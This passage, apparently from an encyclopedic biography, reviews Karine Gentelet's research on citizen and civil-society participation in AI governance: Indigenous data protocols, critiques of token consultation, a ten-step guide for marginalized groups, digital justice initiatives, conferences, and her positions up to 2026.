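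It is less clear how anyone would turn the philosophy into rules. The two authors acknowledge that Indigenous philosophies differ, then work from what they see as common tendencies, which raises Gagné's worry about treating a culture as a fixed essence. They write mostly in the conditional about what such governance would achieve. They have no example of a digital system that a community runs this way, but conclude that one will surely exist in time. The protocols are good evidence that First Peoples can change how outsiders collect data, but weaker evidence that the same will happen with commercial AI.

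### The Paris conference and the collective book

Gentelet presented the chair's work at a one-day conference at the ENS on 31 May 2022. Obvia's *Rethinking Social Justice in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* gives the preliminary programme, in which she was to speak in the morning on best practices for connecting social justice and AI and in the afternoon on citizen governance.

In the morning, Rajat Khosla of Amnesty International had the opening lecture, on human rights and AI, and officials from the French Defender of Rights, the Council of Europe and Canada's foreign ministry were to discuss regulation. The afternoon panel included Nancy Gros-Louis McHugh, with whom Gentelet had edited the research-ethics toolbox; Wanda Muñoz, who campaigns against autonomous weapons in Mexico; the economist Nagla Rizk of the American University in Cairo; and Sabelo Mhlambi, whose work on the African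 philosophy of ubuntu Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne had cited.

The organisers said they wanted to emphasise citizen participation, but nearly everyone on the programme was an official, an academic or a professional advocate. People could attend only in Paris, although a recording was available afterwards. This is normal for an academic conference, but it shows how easily even sympathetic organisers end up with many speakers who represent affected people and few who are there simply because a system has affected them.

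The chair's other main product is a multi-author book that Gentelet edited, *Les intelligences artificielles au prisme de la justice sociale*, with the English title *Considering Artificial Intelligence Through the Lens of Social Justice*. BAnQ's *Bibliographie du Québec* (2023) lists it as a bilingual book published in 2023 by the Presses de l'Université Laval, in a series on ethics, AI and society.

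*Les intelligences artificielles au prisme de la justice sociale* brings together contributors from several disciplines. According to UBC Press, they use the concept of social justice to consider solidarity and dignity as well as justice and fairness, and they propose conditions for deploying AI with respect for human societies. Solidarity and dignity are useful additions because statistical tests of fairness don't capture them, and a benefits office could humiliate its claimants even while treating them all equally.

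One chapter, *La gouvernance par l'intelligence artificielle* (Bouchard and Bernatchez, 2023), is directly about Gentelet's theme. It covers governance by AI and how people learn social justice through citizen participation. Its subtitle suggests that people learn what justice requires by taking part, which is a reason for participation other than reducing bias. The catalogue and the publisher credit Gentelet as the book's editor and do not indicate whether she also wrote a chapter. The book does not seem to have any published reviews.

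### Token consultation

A serious objection to Gentelet's claim that participation reduces bias is that institutions can hold a consultation and change nothing. A ministry might, for example, choose an AI system to assess welfare claims before consulting anyone. It could then send six community groups sixty pages of technical documents, invite them to a two-hour online meeting the next day, and sign the contract. The groups would have participated, but the system would have the same biases as before. The ministry may even benefit, because it could tell critics that it consulted. In 1969, the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein classed consultation as a form of tokenism if nothing guarantees that those in power will act on what they hear.

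Gentelet answers this objection in *Élargir les imaginaires démocratiques et renforcer la société civile*, a report she wrote with Anna Rurka, a lecturer at Université Paris Nanterre and former president of the Council of Europe's conference of international non-governmental organisations. The chair helped to pay for the research, which began in 2021. The researchers interviewed about fifteen civil society organisations that had taken part in European consultations on regulating AI. Gentelet and Rurka concede much of the objection at the start, writing that most consultation tools take no account of the needs of the organisations or the communities concerned.

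They propose rules for the whole process. The organiser should publish the criteria for choosing participants in advance, and include small organisations and conflicting points of view. Participants should help to set the goals and deadlines, and take part in every stage of policymaking, including the earliest. They need plain-language documents, alternatives to digital platforms, and enough time to consult their own members. Before the process starts, all the parties should sign a memorandum of understanding that sets out their roles and responsibilities and how they will give feedback on the consultation.

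These rules would have prevented most of the problems in the welfare example. The groups would have been involved before the ministry chose a system, and would have had time to ask claimants what they thought. But the ministry could follow the rules, listen carefully and still buy the system it wanted. Gentelet and Rurka write that participatory design makes all the democratic actors jointly responsible for decisions, but a memorandum of understanding is a weak way to secure this because it does not normally bind a government in law.

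They also advise organisations to take every opportunity to participate. This is risky if most consultations are as poor as they say, because a well-known organisation lends credibility to a process by joining it. A public refusal would sometimes achieve more, as Indigenous communities that boycott the census evidently believe.

The interviews have limits as evidence. The researchers spoke to volunteers from organisations that had got into the European consultations, so the interviews leave out organisations that never got in. An organisation may also speak for affected people while having few of them as members. The interviews were about the experience of being consulted, so they cannot show whether any AI system became less biased as a result.

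The First Nations research protocol answers the objection better than anything in the report with Rurka. Under the protocol, a community can refuse a project, and a researcher who goes ahead anyway may lose funding. If the six community groups could have blocked the welfare contract, or at least delayed it until an independent audit, the ministry would have had to take their two hours seriously.

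## Work with civil society and current roles, since 2023

On 10 November 2023 the Cyberjustice Laboratory reported that Obvia had made Gentelet its scientific director for collaboration with civil society, meaning community groups, charities, unions and advocacy organisations. The post continued the work of the chair. Obvia had just presented a new team of co-directors and a renewed grant of $15 million from Quebec's public research fund for 2023 to 2028, according to CIRANO's *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin appointed OBVIA's new Scientific Co-director* (2023).

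A separate director handles Obvia's collaboration with public stakeholders. Obvia announced a later holder of that post as one of three appointments to its executive and scientific committees, so Gentelet's directorship probably also gives her some influence over research priorities. Her directorate organises meetings between researchers and civil society groups, and she reviews some of the resulting publications. The post lets her bring groups into the discussion about AI, but other institutions make the decisions, and Obvia, as a research network, cannot require a ministry or company to consult anyone.

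### A guide for project teams

On 30 October 2023 the Cyberjustice Laboratory posted *Participation of Marginalized and/or Under-Represented Groups*, the best-practice guide that sub-project 11 had promised. Gentelet wrote it with two doctoral students, Marie Zumstein of the Université de Montréal and Lily-Cannelle Mathieu of McGill University. The guide is for teams building AI tools meant to improve access to justice.

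Gentelet and her co-authors begin with principles. Marginalized people have little presence in public life but are over-represented in the justice system, so a team should consider social justice well before access to the courts. The marginalized group's needs and human rights should take priority over economic, political or technological goals. Its members must be able to withdraw from the project, and they should help choose its partners and be able to exclude some because of past discrimination or over-criminalization. A shelter for homeless teenagers, for example, could refuse to work alongside the police.

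The authors then give a project team ten steps:

1. Identify the group that the tool may affect, and its history of discrimination and rights violations.
2. Develop a model for that group, without assuming that the same one will suit every community.
3. Audit the data in depth to check that they represent the group adequately.
4. Before designing the project, consult the group's representatives about its needs, values, objectives and internal dynamics.
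5. Involve representatives in the later stages, for instance through a citizen steering committee that reflects how the community is made up and how it works.
6. Keep consulting this committee throughout development and deployment.
7. Take its opinions into account even when they depart from the project's original aims.
8. Have the committee monitor the tool's effects, and make adjustments at any stage.
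9. Give the community the means to take ownership of the technology, such as open technology or technical training.
10. Reassess the tool and the procedure before deploying the same system to another marginalized group.

The French version, *Participation de groupes marginalisés et/ou sous-représentés*, adds that the tenth step means going through all the other recommendations again in full.

Suppose a legal clinic wants a chatbot that helps tenants contest evictions in a district with many recent immigrants. The steering committee might report that tenants fear their complaints will reach the immigration authorities, and ask for a chatbot that keeps no names. Even if the clinic wanted those records to show its funders how many people it had helped, under the seventh step it should take the request seriously. It also has a practical reason to do so, since frightened tenants won't use the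 chatbot.

The guide is less clear about what happens if the clinic refuses. Gentelet and her co-authors say that effective decision-making power is decisive, but "take into account" describes consultation, and they give no procedure for settling a disagreement. Their closest equivalent to the veto in the First Nations research protocol is the right to withdraw. That right appears among the principles but not in the ten steps, so a team that used only the steps could miss it.

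The steps also begin when someone already has an AI tool in mind. Only an annex on AI's harmful effects raises the question of whether a social, economic or political response should come before a technological one. The tenants might prefer a second lawyer to a chatbot, and the best time to say so is before the first step.

### Ways for citizens to raise the alarm

In the same annex, Gentelet and her co-authors warn that people harmed by an AI system may struggle to obtain redress because opaque systems make it hard to establish who is liable. Gentelet returned to this problem in *Needed*, an essay on how citizens could sound the alarm about AI's effects on society. *Issues in Science and Technology* published it on 16 January 2024 as one of eleven essays on AI and society that came out of a working group led by Kate Crawford, Gentelet's predecessor in the chair.

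Gentelet starts from her public talks about AI and human rights, which she gives to audiences including schoolteachers, retirees, union members and First Peoples. People tell her that AI could change their work and lives, but that nobody draws on their experience before deploying it. Some fear legal action if they protest.

She argues that the rules then planned in Europe, Canada and the United States would not help them much. The European Union was attaching requirements to particular uses of AI, and counted hiring, police checks, banking and education among the high-risk ones. A Canadian bill used the same kind of risk assessment, and the US president had called for safety tests, with the results reported to the government. All three plans set up "guardrails for anticipated threats", in her words, but no early warning system for what citizens actually experience.

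Her main example is software that predicts how students will perform. Rural learners in Brazil may differ from urban ones in their fluency in the official language and their access to teachers, materials and good buildings. If there is little data about them, developers fold it into a larger dataset and their needs go unnoticed. A regulator would struggle even to predict this bias, because the necessary information is missing. But a village teacher might notice after one term that the software kept misjudging her pupils.

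Gentelet proposes two main remedies. Canada could strengthen the mandate of an existing office, such as the privacy commissioner, to review AI in the public sector through dataset audits and mandatory impact assessments. She also proposes better access to the courts for citizens, so that they can obtain reparations and because a lawsuit is a public recognition that they have rights. She tells people who feel too ignorant to question AI that anyone can understand the danger of being run over without knowing how an engine works.

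Her diagnosis is stronger than her first remedy, the audit. Audits are useful, but auditors carry them out, and the Brazilian teacher would still need somewhere to report what she had seen and someone obliged to investigate. Going to court doesn't help people who don't know that an algorithm influenced a decision, because they have no reason to sue over it.

Two replies in *Inviting Civil Society Into the AI Conversation* (2024), published by the same magazine, support her but show what more her proposals would need. The executive director of the Observatoire québécois des inégalités, a Quebec research body on inequality, wrote that civil society groups need money to develop expertise, but that researchers often ask them for in-kind contributions before letting them join a project. In an Imagine Canada survey of charities, 61 per cent of respondents said they did not understand how AI could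 apply to their sector.

The other reply came from a lawyer at the Center for Law and Social Policy in the United States. Community leaders in Baltimore won a federal lawsuit against a police drone programme that had recorded the movements of nearly 90 per cent of the city's 585,000 residents. The suit ended the surveillance but did not bring the "rightful reparations" that Gentelet wants. Courts can stop a harmful system, at least one as conspicuous as this, but repairing the damage would probably take new law.

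The rules have changed since. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets anyone complain to a national authority about a suspected breach and gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions. This meets part of Gentelet's criticism, although a harm that breaks no rule in the Act may still fall outside the complaints procedure. The Canadian and US measures she considered insufficient both ended in January 2025. Canada's bill died when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued, and President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI.

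### Digital justice initiatives

The guide drew on a study of what marginalized groups were already doing with technology. In the Obvia brief on that study, Gentelet and colleagues say they chose initiatives that were under way, that marginalized groups or communities had developed for themselves, and that used digital technology or AI to pursue a social justice goal. The researchers searched the web in English and French from 2019 to 2021. Between 2020 and 2022, they also interviewed about a dozen people involved in some of the initiatives.

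They do not name the initiatives or say how many there are in total. Their map marks seventeen countries, six of them in Latin America. Canada is not marked, perhaps because Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne had already written about First Peoples there. The groups' reasons for turning to technology include femicide, land claims, disappearing languages, corruption and faulty official data.

The researchers sort the initiatives into seven categories. Six largely match strategies in the 2021 article on First Peoples: counter-mapping, counter-surveillance, popular education, data representation and sovereignty, data witnessing, and justice by design. Data witnessing means using large amounts of data to prove that an injustice is systematic. In justice by design, a group helps design a tool so that it fits the group's idea of justice. The seventh category, citizen mobilisation, brings different people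 and organisations together behind a cause.

Two projects from outside the study illustrate the categories. Sophie Toupin of Université Laval presented both at a 2024 Obvia meeting (Landrys, 2025, *Synthèse des Rencontres inégalités et intelligence artificielle*). AymurAI is software that helps criminal courts in Latin America collect and share data on gender-based violence. If a women's organisation used the data to show that courts in one region rarely convicted violent husbands, that would be data witnessing. The other project, from 2017, is close to justice by design. Feminists met to work out what data a feminist chatbot would need, and learned how AI tools work in the process.

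AymurAI also shows that "by and for" can be hard to apply. The software may serve women well, but its users are courts, which are not a marginalized group.

Gentelet and colleagues found that the communities were close to the people managing the initiatives and their data, which they call horizontal governance. They report that communities trusted the initiatives more, made their own decisions and dealt with problems early, whereas governments and companies tended to react late. Some communities chose not to work with certain institutions. The researchers conclude that tools should be local and "by and for" their users whenever possible, and they advise against large-scale initiatives.

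These findings are plausible, but the method cannot establish all of them. The researchers included only ongoing initiatives, so they left out any mapping project that collapsed when its only programmer left. Failed projects may have had horizontal governance too. The evidence of greater trust comes at least partly from people involved in the initiatives, who have reason to think well of them. The researchers also searched only in English and French, so they must have missed some groups that publish in Spanish or Portuguese, even though Latin America is prominent on the map.

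The study is also better evidence about digital organising than about AI. Many of the tools in the brief, such as mobile apps and maps, need no AI, and the researchers do not say how many initiatives used AI. They finished searching the web in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

Basing the guide on this research raises another difficulty, because the initiatives belong to the communities that made them, whereas the guide is for teams that build a tool for someone else. A tenants' union that maps evictions already has its members' trust. A clinic that recruits five tenants to a steering committee copies part of the union's way of working, but it still has to earn the tenants' trust, and it can close the project when its grant runs out. The ninth step, which helps the community take ownership of the technology, does the most to reduce this difference.

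The research took a long time to reach an academic journal. Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne had submitted a paper on data activism to *Communication & Society* and another, *Social Justice from the Margins*, to a special issue of *Social Movement Studies*. Both seem to come from the same research. Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne's article with Mathieu, *Social Justice Through Digital Empowerment*, appeared in the *Canadian Journal of Communication* in 2026.

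In the article, they present the initiatives as expressions of communities' agency, cultural values and ways of knowing. They argue that the initiatives let people challenge systemic exclusion, take part in politics and assert data sovereignty. In 2021, Gentelet and Bahary-Dionne discussed data sovereignty as an Indigenous claim. Extending it to marginalized groups in general is not straightforward. A First Nation has a government that can hold data and sign an agreement with a university, but migrant workers or tenants usually have no such body, so someone must first decide who may speak for them.

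### Meetings and conferences

Gentelet's directorate brought together more than sixty people from research and civil society in Montreal on 31 October and 1 November 2024 to discuss inequality and AI. She chaired the closing round table and was the scientific reviewer of the meeting's synthesis, written by Daniella Landrys, a doctoral student in sociology. Landrys attributes all the arguments to the invited speakers, so the meeting is better evidence of the debate Gentelet helped organise than of Gentelet's own views.

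Several speakers shared her doubts about consultation. Tomasz Hollanek of the University of Cambridge distinguished three kinds of participation: unpaid labour, occasional consultation, and justice, in which marginalized groups have real influence over the result. At the round table, the organisation Co-Savoir criticised projects that invite other perspectives only after specialists have set the framework. The First Nations of Quebec and Labrador Health and Social Services Commission called for policies that apply the OCAP principles. It also described more basic obstacles, such as poor Internet access in remote communities and services in French or English, which may be a resident's second or third language.

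Élise Degrave and Périne Brotcorne presented a digital code that came out of workshops in a disadvantaged Belgian neighbourhood. Its central demand was a right not to use the Internet. Such a right would suit the people Gentelet had written about in 2020, who lost access when governments moved services online.

Los Angeles used a vulnerability score to decide which homeless people should get help with housing. The American political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued that the score merely rationed a supply that was too small after years of underinvestment, while giving officials moral cover for refusing people. Letting homeless people participate through a steering committee might make the ranking fairer, but the committee could not create more homes unless it also had some say over the housing budget.

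The meeting also supported the point about money made in reply to Gentelet's essay. About a hundred people answered an October 2024 survey, mainly about AI in their organisations. Their main obstacles to learning about AI were a lack of expertise, time and funds. A group with these constraints would struggle to staff a steering committee through every stage of the guide.

On 11 February 2025, Gentelet was on the programme for two sessions at the École normale supérieure in Paris. One launched a global coalition for inclusive AI governance, and the other was about a citizen-centred approach to AI, democracy and social justice. The session titles fit her published views, but the programme has no summary of her remarks.

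A year later she attended the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi with Gabrielle Boily, a student member of Obvia. Obvia announced their presence under a headline about an international call for AI that serves humanity. The summit invited more than a hundred countries, according to IDRC, Canada's international development research agency. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, report that it recorded 600,000 participants, yet critics accused it of corporate capture and of physically excluding civil society. This made it an awkward setting for a director of collaboration with civil society, but it is unclear whether Gentelet spoke about these criticisms.

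She was also listed as a keynote speaker for the 2026 conference of FARI, a Brussels institute that works on AI for the common good. FARI's *Keynote speech 1* lists a 45-minute morning slot and includes her biography, but no title for the talk. The biography describes her research on citizen participation and the role of civil society in AI governance, which may well have been the subject of her talk.

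### Posts as of December 2026

Gentelet is a full professor in UQO's Department of Social Sciences and Obvia's scientific director for collaboration with civil society. The University of Ottawa also lists her as an associate member of its Centre for Law, Technology and Society, and as a researcher at CIERA and the Cyberjustice Laboratory.

The date of her promotion to full professor is uncertain. She was still an associate professor in the 2023 guide, and FARI calls her a full professor in a biography that mentions her 2026 article. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *New article from Karine Gentelet* (2026), last updated on 23 June, lists her as an associate professor, which would put the promotion in the second half of 2026. But that notice repeats the description of her in the older Obvia brief almost word for word, so the title it gives may be outdated. The safest estimate is that she was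 promoted between late 2023 and the FARI conference.

In a letter dated 8 April 2026, Gentelet applied to rejoin the board of Amnistie internationale Canada francophone, which she had once chaired. She offered experience in the governance of international organisations and in information technology, including AI, both of which the section was looking for. From 2022 to 2024 she had sat on a committee that reviewed membership status in the Amnesty movement, and she already represented the section in the Amnesty Tech collective on AI and human rights.

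She gave personal reasons for her candidacy, writing that growing threats to democracy and the retreat of human rights had left her with a strong feeling of powerlessness, and that she had decided to return to more direct activism. The result of her candidacy is unconfirmed. FARI's biography of her doesn't mention a seat on the board, but it covers only her academic career.
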